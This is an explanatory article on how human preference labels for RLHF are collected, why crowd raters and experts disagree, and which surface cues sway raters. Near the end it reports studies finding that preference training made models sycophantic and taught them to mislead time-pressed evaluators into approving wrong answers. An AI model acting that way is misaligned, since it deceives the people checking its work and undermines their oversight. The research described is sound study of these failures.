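# Why crowd raters and experts disagree about AI outputs, and what reward models learn from it

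## How human judgments become training data

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a huge collection of writing, until it can continue almost any passage. The model is then fluent, but it does not reliably do what a user asks, because following an instruction is a different task from continuing a passage. Developers address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, and further training shifts the model toward the kind of answer they preferred. Many of these people are crowd raters, paid through a platform or contractor to judge answers on subjects they have no special knowledge of. Experts, meaning people with recognised training or practice in the subject, often judge the same pair of answers differently, so the finished model depends partly on who compared the answers.

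Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) gave the method its best-known form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They found that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Much of the method has changed since then, but its treatment of a single human label has changed much less.

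### One prompt, from rater to model

*Lecture 2* of Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF uses a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B says something vague about light and the atmosphere and adds that it is basically physics. A rater picks A, and the developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer as a preference label. The label doesn't include the reason for the choice, so a physicist who checked the mechanism and a passer-by who liked the firmer tone would leave identical entries.

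An answer labeled "chosen" is only better than the alternative on the screen, as Lambert points out in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If both answers are wrong, the rater still picks one and the model still trains on the result. Many interfaces ask how much better the winner is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or, in Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, an eight-point scale with no tie option. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces these ratings to chosen and rejected before training.

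Some developers show the same pair to several people and combine their verdicts, which is called aggregation. Suppose three raters see the sky answers and two choose A. Majority rule records a win for A, while a rule that keeps proportions records two-thirds for A. Aggregation can bring labels closer to researchers' judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement with the researchers was 72% for single raters and 77% for the most common label among three raters.

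The labels then go into a reward model, usually a language model refitted to output one number, a score, for any prompt and answer. The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

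$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.8 and answer B at 0.7. The difference is 1.1, and *e* to the power −1.1 is about 0.33. The model therefore predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/(1 + 0.33), or about 75%. Adding ten to both scores would not change this prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Equal scores give a probability of 50%.

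Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With the numbers above, a label for A has a penalty of −log 0.75, or about 0.29. A label for B has a penalty of −log 0.25, or about 1.39, and changes the scores much more, moving them closer together. If many raters judged this pair and three-quarters chose A, the best-fitting difference between the scores would be the logarithm of 3, again about 1.1. The scores estimate how raters will vote, so they track correctness only as far as the votes do. The formula does not account for who cast each vote.

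No developer collects enough votes to fit each pair separately, so the reward model has to generalise from the pairs people judged to answers nobody has read. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for this step. They asked raters to rank four to nine answers at a time, because one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

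$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The second term measures how far the model π has drifted from its starting point π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets how heavily that drift counts. Without the penalty, the language model can find odd answers that the reward model overrates. People take no direct part at this stage: the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it carried no human labels at all. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the preference labels directly, so the raters' choices still drive the result.

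In 2025 and 2026, developers use automatic checks as the reward where software can verify an answer, as in mathematics and code. They get many of their other labels from language models, at under a cent each, while a human label costs one to ten dollars or more. Developers still use human preference labels for qualities with no checkable answer, and Lambert reports in *Lecture 7* that the leading laboratories still treat these labels as a competitive advantage. The exact mix of human and machine labels used to train the newest models is not public.

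### Who the raters are

Some developers send comparisons to a labelling company and have little direct contact with its workers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study, did this with Scale AI, supplying written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves. Others build a smaller team. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, chose them with a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Part of the screening compared candidates' judgments with the researchers' own, which served as gold labels, meaning labels that the developer treats as correct when testing raters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore learned the preferences of these contractors and researchers, not "human values" in any wider sense.

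Platform work has continued alongside newer methods. A clause in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, describes hiring workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

Lambert describes the commercial collection of preference data as slow and wasteful. A small contract might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Much of the early data may be thrown away while the buyer and vendor settle what the instructions mean. Buyers who want raters able to judge mathematics or code have to book them weeks ahead. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outside researchers comparing types of raters therefore depend on a few academic datasets.

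MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd raters and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref defines an expert as someone with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the comparisons where each group was internally unanimous. The same paper also examines MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, where it compares outside experts with the people who wrote the benchmark. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared its raters with its own researchers, whose authority came from having set the task. "Expert" can therefore mean someone who has a degree in the field, passed a screening test, or wrote the questions or set the task, and a gap measured against one kind of expert may not hold for another.

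Which of them should count depends on what the label is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical analysis, separates three roles that developers tend to run together:

- A rater may extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time for. The best rater is then whoever predicts the designers best, and the designers may overrule any label they dislike.
- A rater may supply evidence. If the question is whether a medical answer is true, qualifications matter. If it is whether most people would find a joke offensive, an ordinary member of the public may be as good a witness as anyone.
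- A rater may hold some authority to decide how the system behaves, as a member of a representative sample, much as a juror does.

When a crowd rater and an expert disagree, the difference is plainly an error only if the label serves as evidence about a fact in the expert's field. On a question of tone, it could be a matter of taste, which the expert's degree would not settle. Coyne finds that labelling instructions often don't state the label's role. In 2022, for example, contractors had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but were not told whose idea of harm to apply. He suggests that this vagueness may explain some of the low agreement in published data.

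### Random and systematic disagreement

Raters get tired, misread a line or click the wrong button. If these mistakes have no consistent direction, the disagreement they cause is random, and collecting more labels reduces its effect. Disagreement is systematic when the differences go in the same direction across raters or items, and averaging more labels does not remove it.

Suppose a question has one correct answer, and an expert who checks it always picks that answer. In the first case, each crowd rater independently has a 30% chance of picking the wrong answer. In the second case, the wrong answer is longer, and each crowd rater has a 60% chance of picking it because length looks like thoroughness. The table shows how often a majority vote of the crowd raters is wrong in each case.

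| Raters per question | Scattered errors (30% each) | Shared lean (60% each) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 9 | 10% | 73% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |

Collecting more labels helps when crowd raters' errors are scattered, because the majority converges on the expert's verdict, but it makes a wrong majority verdict more likely when raters share a bias. The two cases are hard to tell apart from a few labels, because two crowd raters would agree with each other 58% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second.

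Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates about machine-made labels, that human preference data is "high-noise, low-bias" while synthetic data is low-noise and high-bias. He presents this as folklore, and it can only be a relative claim, because his own textbook warns of several biases in human labels that pass easily into the finished model. These include a preference for long answers, for flattery and for whatever comes first in a response. If crowd raters share these biases, their data is both noisy and biased, and averaging their labels removes only the noise.

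### Agreement, and agreement by luck

The usual summary of how well raters match is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two of them give the same label. The figure means little without a baseline, since two people who flip coins over a pair of answers will match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over luck the raters achieved:

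$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement rate and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the rate expected by chance. The raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed with one another on 72% of training comparisons, against 50% for random choice. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.44, which means that 72% is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

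The chance baseline depends on the task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, raters chose among four texts, so chance alone would produce 25% agreement. The researchers matched their hired raters on 46% of summaries, which gives 0.28 on the same formula. That is lower than 0.44, but the gap is smaller than the raw percentages suggest. The baseline also depends on the raters' habits, because kappa is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. The calculation for the summaries assumed an even split. If two raters comparing pairs of answers both picked the left-hand one 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and an agreement rate of 72% would yield a kappa of only 0.13.

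High agreement between raters is weaker evidence of good labels than developers often assume. The contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues had screened agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This difference doesn't show that screening made the labels worse. Kappa doesn't solve the problem, because it corrects only for agreement by chance. Two raters who always choose the longer answer will agree on every item, and if the longer answer appears on the left half the time, their kappa is 1. Their habit can be detected only by comparing their labels with those of someone who used a different criterion, such as an expert who checked the answers.

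## How large the gap is, and how to tell it from noise

MultiPref includes the individual labels from the two crowd raters and two experts who judged each pair of answers, so outsiders can compare the two groups directly. The answers came from six language models, and raters could call a tie. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that both groups came from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. MultiPref therefore measures the difference that a relevant graduate degree makes among people who take paid online work. The difference between the general public and practising specialists may be larger.

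In an August 2026 preprint, Jha looked at the 2,885 of 10,461 comparisons on which the two crowd raters agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd's verdict differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265 comparisons), and on the other 14.4%, one group called a tie where the other picked a winner.

Jha left out the other 72% of the dataset because a two-person group that splits has no majority. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of all comparisons. Keeping those comparisons requires a rule for splits, and that rule largely determines the result. If every split counts as a tie, the groups choose opposite winners on 2.5% of the full dataset. If a split goes to answer A whenever either rater chose A, and otherwise to B, the figure is 29.8%.

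Jha ranked six models by win rate, once using the experts' verdicts and once using the crowd's, and got the same order both times. With only six models, this is weak evidence that the ranking is stable. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and the difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two adjacent models swap places when that difference is larger than the gap between them. The closest pair were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples.

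A longer ranking would be more fragile because its models' win rates would be closer together. The six win rates spanned about 20 points, so ten models spread evenly over that range would be 2.2 points apart. Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one of the ten would change rank, and a near certainty that at least one would with twenty models. In these estimates, the whole shift is due to the change of group. Replacing the two experts with two others would also have moved the win rates, but Jha does not estimate by how much.

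### How many reversals chance would produce

The 9.2% has the same problem. Suppose that the groups do not differ at all, and that every rater, crowd or expert, picks answer A with probability 0.8. Two raters then agree on A with probability 0.8², or 0.64, and on B with probability 0.2², or 0.04, so a pair is unanimous 68% of the time. The share of doubly unanimous items on which the two pairs name opposite winners is

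$$\frac{2(0.64)(0.04)}{(0.68)^2} \approx 0.11$$

So identical groups would reverse each other's preferences on 11% of these items, more than Jha found. The calculation leaves out ties, and its result depends heavily on how lopsided the raters' preference is.

| Chance that any rater picks A | Both pairs unanimous | Opposite winners among those |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 27% | 43% |
| 70% | 34% | 26% |
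| 80% | 46% | 11% |
| 90% | 67% | 2% |

This doesn't prove that MultiPref's reversals are luck, because nobody knows the right probability, and it varies from one comparison to the next. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reproduces two comparisons of summaries from OpenAI's data, each with 22 votes. One split 11 to 11 and the other 22 to 0. If raters are evenly divided on an item, two unanimous pairs of raters from the same crowd will pick opposite winners half the time, and if everyone prefers the same answer they never will. With two raters in each group, an analyst cannot tell which kind of item produced a given reversal.

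Jha compared MT-Bench's writers with outside experts, which gives a rough idea of how often two groups disagree when neither consists of crowd raters. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, close to the 9.2% in MultiPref. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the questions and models were different, but a reversal rate of this size can evidently arise between two groups that both have a claim to expertise.

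Jha found that crowd and expert majority labels in MultiPref differed at nearly the same rate, between 48% and 51%, whether the two models being compared had similar or very different win rates. Chance explains this pattern less well, because raters should agree more often when one answer is clearly better, and Gooding and Mansoor argue that this difference in quality strongly influences agreement. The pattern is limited evidence, however, because a model's overall win rate is a poor guide to which of two particular answers is better. Jha also found that language models acting as judges agreed slightly more with the crowd than with the experts, but that could happen because the experts' labels were noisier.

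Raters can also disagree for understandable reasons that don't divide crowd raters from experts. Zhang and colleagues found clear disagreement about the winner among all four raters on about 39% of MultiPref's comparisons. When they read a sample, they traced most of the disagreement to things like length, format and vague prompts, and only a minority to errors in the answers. They conclude that the disagreement is not simple noise, which is fair for individual raters. But if half the crowd raters and half the experts like short answers, a crowd rater and an expert will disagree no more often than two experts will, so such differences of taste act as noise when the two groups are compared.

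### What a baseline requires

To isolate a gap between groups, a study has to measure how often members of the same group disagree, using the same items, instructions and scale. For Jha's reversal rate, this takes at least four raters per group, so that one pair of experts can be compared with another. Larger groups provide a further check, because chance reversals become rarer as groups grow. If every rater in both groups picks A with probability 0.8, the majorities of two nine-person groups will disagree on about 4% of items, and those of two 25-person groups on fewer than 0.1%. Any reversals that persist at that size reflect a real difference between the groups.

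Two raters per group are enough for a simpler test based on the agreement rate. Suppose experts pick A on some item with probability *p*, and crowd raters with probability *q*. Two experts agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², two crowd raters with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and an expert and a crowd rater with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Subtracting the mixed rate from the average of the two within-group rates leaves

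$$(p - q)^2$$

The difference between average within-group agreement and mixed-pair agreement is zero when both groups pick output A at the same rate, however much individuals vary, and positive when they don't. If experts pick A 80% of the time and crowd raters 60%, two experts agree 68% of the time and two crowd raters 52%, which averages 60%, while an expert and a crowd rater agree 56% of the time. A 20-point difference in preference lowers agreement by only four points, so a study needs many items to detect it. MultiPref has enough raters per item for this test, but Jha gives a disagreement rate only for pairs of experts.

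*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that hired raters agreed with OpenAI's researchers at least as often (77%) as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that its researchers and crowd raters agreed only about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor. Anthropic had selected these raters for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, expecting good writers to be good judges, and had not screened them for agreement.

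With two options and an even split between them, Anthropic's 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26. Anthropic and OpenAI used different tasks, so the difference between 63% and OpenAI's 77% isn't necessarily the effect of using less carefully selected raters. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries, against about 80% on the easiest. Anthropic's figure could therefore come from a real gap between researchers and crowd raters, from pairs of answers that were close in quality, or from both. Telling these apart would require knowing how often two Anthropic researchers agree on the same conversations.

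### Translations: two groups of professionals and a crowd

Research on machine translation comes closer to the comparison that preference data lacks. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) took translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, and added human translations. Crowd raters and six professional translators scored them from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Six other professionals marked errors instead, and the researchers converted these into penalty points, with five for most major errors and one for most minor ones. Comparing the two professional groups' rankings shows how well one set of professionals reproduces another's judgments, though their different methods should make agreement harder to achieve.

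For Chinese to English, the raters judged 2,000 segments in ten versions, two of which were by human translators. The table shows five of the ten versions, with their ranks in brackets. Fewer penalty points are better.

| Version | Crowd score | Professional score | Penalty points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
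| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 5.85 (10) |

Ten versions make 45 pairs. The two groups of professionals never ranked a pair in opposite orders, although one pair tied on the professionals' scores. The crowd's ranking contradicted the penalty points on 18 pairs, compared with about 22 for a random order. Both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations highest, while the crowd ranked a machine translation above both.

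Noise probably accounts for part of this. The crowd supplied one rating per segment and the professionals three, and eight of the crowd's ten averages lie within 0.12 points of each other, so small errors could reorder them. Noise is less likely to explain the crowd's higher scores, because crowd raters scored all ten versions higher than the professionals did, and the same was true of all ten English-to-German versions.

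A uniform bonus would do no harm in preference data, because it cancels when a rater compares two answers. In the English-to-German scores, however, the bonus was uneven. Crowd raters scored the best human translation 0.15 points higher than the professionals did and the weakest machine translation 1.53 points higher, which reduced the gap between the two from 1.84 points to 0.46. The crowd's ranking for English-to-German was still close to the ranking by penalty points, disagreeing on four of the 45 pairs of systems, compared with one for the professionals who gave scores. As in Jha's ranking of six models, the order can change little even when individual labels change a lot, if the systems are far enough apart.

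*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes the same leniency in an earlier project involving 11 languages. In every language pair, crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks for fluency and adequacy than professionals did, so the difference is systematic in the sense used here.

The gap has also affected claims about what machines can do. A 2018 announcement that machines had matched human translators on Chinese news relied on judgments from bilingual crowd workers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) repeated the evaluation with professional translators and with bilingual people who had no translation qualifications. Freitag and colleagues cite it among the studies in which professionals could tell human from machine translations where crowd workers could not. The translation systems in all these studies are long out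 of date, but the comparison of raters may matter more for newer ones. Freitag and colleagues warn that as translations improve, rater noise and bias are more likely to hide the remaining differences.

### Summaries: shared mistakes and scattered ones

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected crowd and expert scores for summaries that 16 models wrote of 100 news articles. Raters scored each summary out of five for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency, meaning factual agreement with the article. For an article about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, the crowd gave a higher consistency score to a summary with a factual mistake than to one whose facts the experts accepted. The first summary claimed that the incident was caught on a manhole cover, and it received 3.4 from the crowd and 2.0 from the experts. The second was garbled and contained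 the phrase "caught on camera camera camera", and it received 3.2 from the crowd and 5.0 from the experts.

The researchers selected these examples, but the full set of scores shows little more agreement between the two groups. *HaRiM+* (2022), a later paper, plotted both groups' averaged scores and found no visible relation between them. If random error in the crowd's scores were large enough to explain this, crowd raters should barely have agreed with one another. On Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, Fabbri and colleagues report 0.49 for the crowd and 0.41 for the experts' first round of scoring. Under the test above, moderate agreement within each group and almost none between them indicates a systematic gap.

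The comparison between experts and crowd raters is flawed because Fabbri and colleagues gave the experts further instructions after the first round, which raised their agreement. The published expert scores therefore reflect more guidance as well as more knowledge. The extra guidance probably helps explain why *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), which reused the data, found that experts agreed with one another more closely than crowd raters did when ranking systems by relevance.

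None of this shows who is right, because no summary has a known correct score. *LongEval* (2023) describes a small trial in which researchers put errors into summaries and asked people to find them, so the correct answers were known. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, were right 62% of the time on a two-way choice, even though they held the site's "Master's" qualification and had approval ratings above 90%. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. The workers also agreed with each other less, with a kappa of 0.15 compared with 0.71 for the freelancers.

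Much of the crowd's shortfall here looks like noise, because the workers agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by guessing. The crowd in *SummEval*, by contrast, was fairly consistent and still failed to match the experts. The freelancers' advantage was in reading and writing, not in knowledge of the texts' subjects, so the trial provides little evidence about tasks that need specialist knowledge.

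### How far experts agree with each other

An expert's verdict is a weaker standard if another expert would have given a different one. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 answers to invented mental health prompts. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written each one. They rated eight qualities from 1 to 5, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm. They first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice cases.

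Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. For a single psychiatrist's score, the figure ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.22–0.56.

The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer states the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. According to the interviews, the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

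The psychiatrists' broader priorities also differed. One first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and usually passed answers that avoided direct harm. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third looked for cultural context and thought advice suited to one community could be completely wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that further discussion would not settle such differences, because agreement would require someone to give up a defensible view of good care.

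Their statistics support that conclusion less strongly than the interviews do. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which they interpret as some psychiatrists scoring answers low when others scored them high. But a constant difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha, even if nobody reverses anyone else's ranking. That difference would cancel out in a preference label, which compares two answers judged by the same person. On boundaries, however, the strict psychiatrist would have called most comparisons a tie.

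Disagreement was also greater on some of the most dangerous subjects. The psychiatrists' scores differed by an average of 0.60 points on answers about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference is statistically significant but modest on a five-point scale. The study had no crowd raters, so it cannot show whether lay people would have disagreed more. Each psychiatrist also scored each answer only once, so it cannot show how often they would have changed their own scores.

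In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had nine experts score business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, then score some of them again about three months later. Three of the experts came from language-technology research and six from the IT industry. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. All three percentages are multiples of one-eighth, so the experts may have re-scored only eight cases, and the exact figures deserve little weight.

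Asking experts to explain their standards did not make their scores much easier to reproduce. Lin and colleagues adjusted a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate each expert, first using only the expert's background and then adding the criteria the expert claimed to apply. Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or they may have described standards they worked out only after scoring. The result could also be due to the method, since Lin and colleagues tried only one way of adding the criteria to one model.

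## What raters judge by when they cannot check an answer

Checking an answer takes knowledge and time. A rater who is short of either still has to pick a winner, and often judges by surface cues such as how long the answer is, how well it reads and how sure it sounds. Anyone can judge these without checking whether the answer is right. Other raters in the same position use the same cues, so they make similar mistakes.

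Whether a shared lean is strong enough to mislead a majority depends partly on how often raters can check. Suppose each crowd rater can check 30% of comparisons and picks the longer answer 80% of the time on the rest. When the longer answer is wrong, a rater picks it with probability 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. If the same raters tossed a coin whenever they couldn't check, the figure would be only 35%, although they would know no more. If *k* is the share of comparisons a rater can check, and *f* is how often the rater follows the cue on the rest, a large panel will choose a wrong answer that has the cue in its favour whenever

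$$(1 - k)f > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When the longer answer is correct, the same crowd rater picks it 86% of the time, and an expert who can check 90% of comparisons picks it 98% of the time, so the majorities of the two groups will agree. Crowd labels can therefore look good on average and still be reliably wrong when the worse answer is longer.

Crowd raters should do better when everything they need is on the screen. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers from Prolific labelled TikTok content for hate speech, and one expert relabelled 120 of the items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Unanimous crowd raters and experts agreed much less often in MultiPref, although the comparison is loose because MultiPref allowed ties.

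### Length and fluency

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how much raters care about errors by deliberately including some in the answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the grammar and the number of false claims, and edited the results by hand. The crowd raters were 377 Mechanical Turk workers with long records of approved work. The 20 experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were better educated than a typical crowd, but they were not specialists in the questions' subjects.

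Wu and Aji turned the judgments into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Every type of answer starts at 1,000, and a type rated 100 points above another has an expected score of about 64% against it, with a tie counting as half a win. The table shows how many points a correct answer of about 100 words lost with each change.

| Change to the answer | Crowd | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut to about 50 words | −121 | −133 |
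| Grammatical mistakes | −76 | −54 |
| Several major factual errors | −66 | −270 |

The crowd and the experts disliked short answers about equally. But the experts penalized errors twice as heavily as brevity, while the crowd penalized errors about half as heavily as brevity. So the crowd rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones (1025 to 970), while the experts rated them below (892 to 1029).

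Some of the errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji had left out questions that required special knowledge, so the crowd probably missed such errors through lack of effort or attention. The raters may instead have noticed the errors but valued detail more. A second round makes this less likely, because when asked about accuracy alone, the crowd gave short answers with major errors almost the same score as short correct answers (955 points and 963).

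The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, which makes their ratings less certain than the crowd's. Wu and Aji also note that their criteria included the level of detail, so raters who favoured longer answers were partly following instructions.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separated length from correctness more cleanly. They showed people on Prolific a language model's answer to a question, with an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Many of the questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions on which people without training in the subject do little better than guess. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

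The evidence on fluency is thinner. In Wu and Aji's ratings, the crowd penalised bad grammar about as much as major factual errors, while the experts penalised the factual errors five times as much as the bad grammar. The *SummEval* crowd's low mark for the garbled but accurate summary fits this pattern. But when Wu and Aji asked about language alone, both groups had trouble recognising spelling and grammar mistakes, which suggests small slips may not affect many verdicts.

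### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether answers seem more accurate when they sound confident. They gave several language models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowd raters from Prolific then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers also annotated 300 answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors. They called these annotations "expert" in quotation marks because they were more careful than the crowd raters, not more knowledgeable about the subjects.

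| Tone of the answer | Answers with a factual error, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd marked errors about two-thirds less often in authoritative answers than in cautious ones, while the researchers marked them twice as often. The rise in real errors is less certain than the crowd's failure to see them, because the 300 answers were split across five sets of instructions, with only about 60 for each. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowd's rates may be low in every row because the researchers kept only the most common mark from several raters, which discards an error that only one person spotted.

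The raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. Their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes on each pair and had little time to search.

Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so inattention does not fully explain their errors. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, despite an instruction to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and that it influences their judgment of each detail. Long words and technical terms, however, made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowd raters reported.

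Tone can help raters judge an answer if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right, but not if the model sounds equally sure of everything. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote models' explanations to sound unsure when the model's internal probabilities were low and confident when they were high. Participants were then better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Raters' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people given supporting material for checking claims reported an average confidence above 0.6 out of 1 even on the judgments they got wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy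 rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Agreement with the reader

Raters may also favour an answer because they already share its opinion. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), 40 crowd raters read posts, each with one reply by a person and one by GPT-3.5. They marked which messages they agreed with, then chose the reply more likely to change the poster's mind. When they agreed with only the GPT-3.5 reply, they chose it in 31 of 33 cases, and when they agreed with only the human reply, they chose it in 6 of 9.

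The raters generally preferred the GPT-3.5 replies, choosing them in 49 of the 58 cases where they agreed with both replies or neither. The evidence that agreement matters therefore comes mainly from the nine cases that went against this trend. It is also unclear whether the raters agreed with a reply before they preferred it, since a persuasive reply may have won their agreement. Hosking and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Mrinank Sharma and others, who found in 2023 that training on preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

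### When qualified people run out of time

People with relevant training also rely on shortcuts when they are in a hurry. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved a language model's wrong answers before and after the model's preference training. Thirty-five people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than most people can read in that time. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts.

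| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages; people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages; general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's answers were hardly more accurate after training. In the first row's setting, evaluators misjudged 42.9% of all answers, right or wrong, before training and 58.5% after. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so errors with no consistent direction cannot explain the 58.5%.

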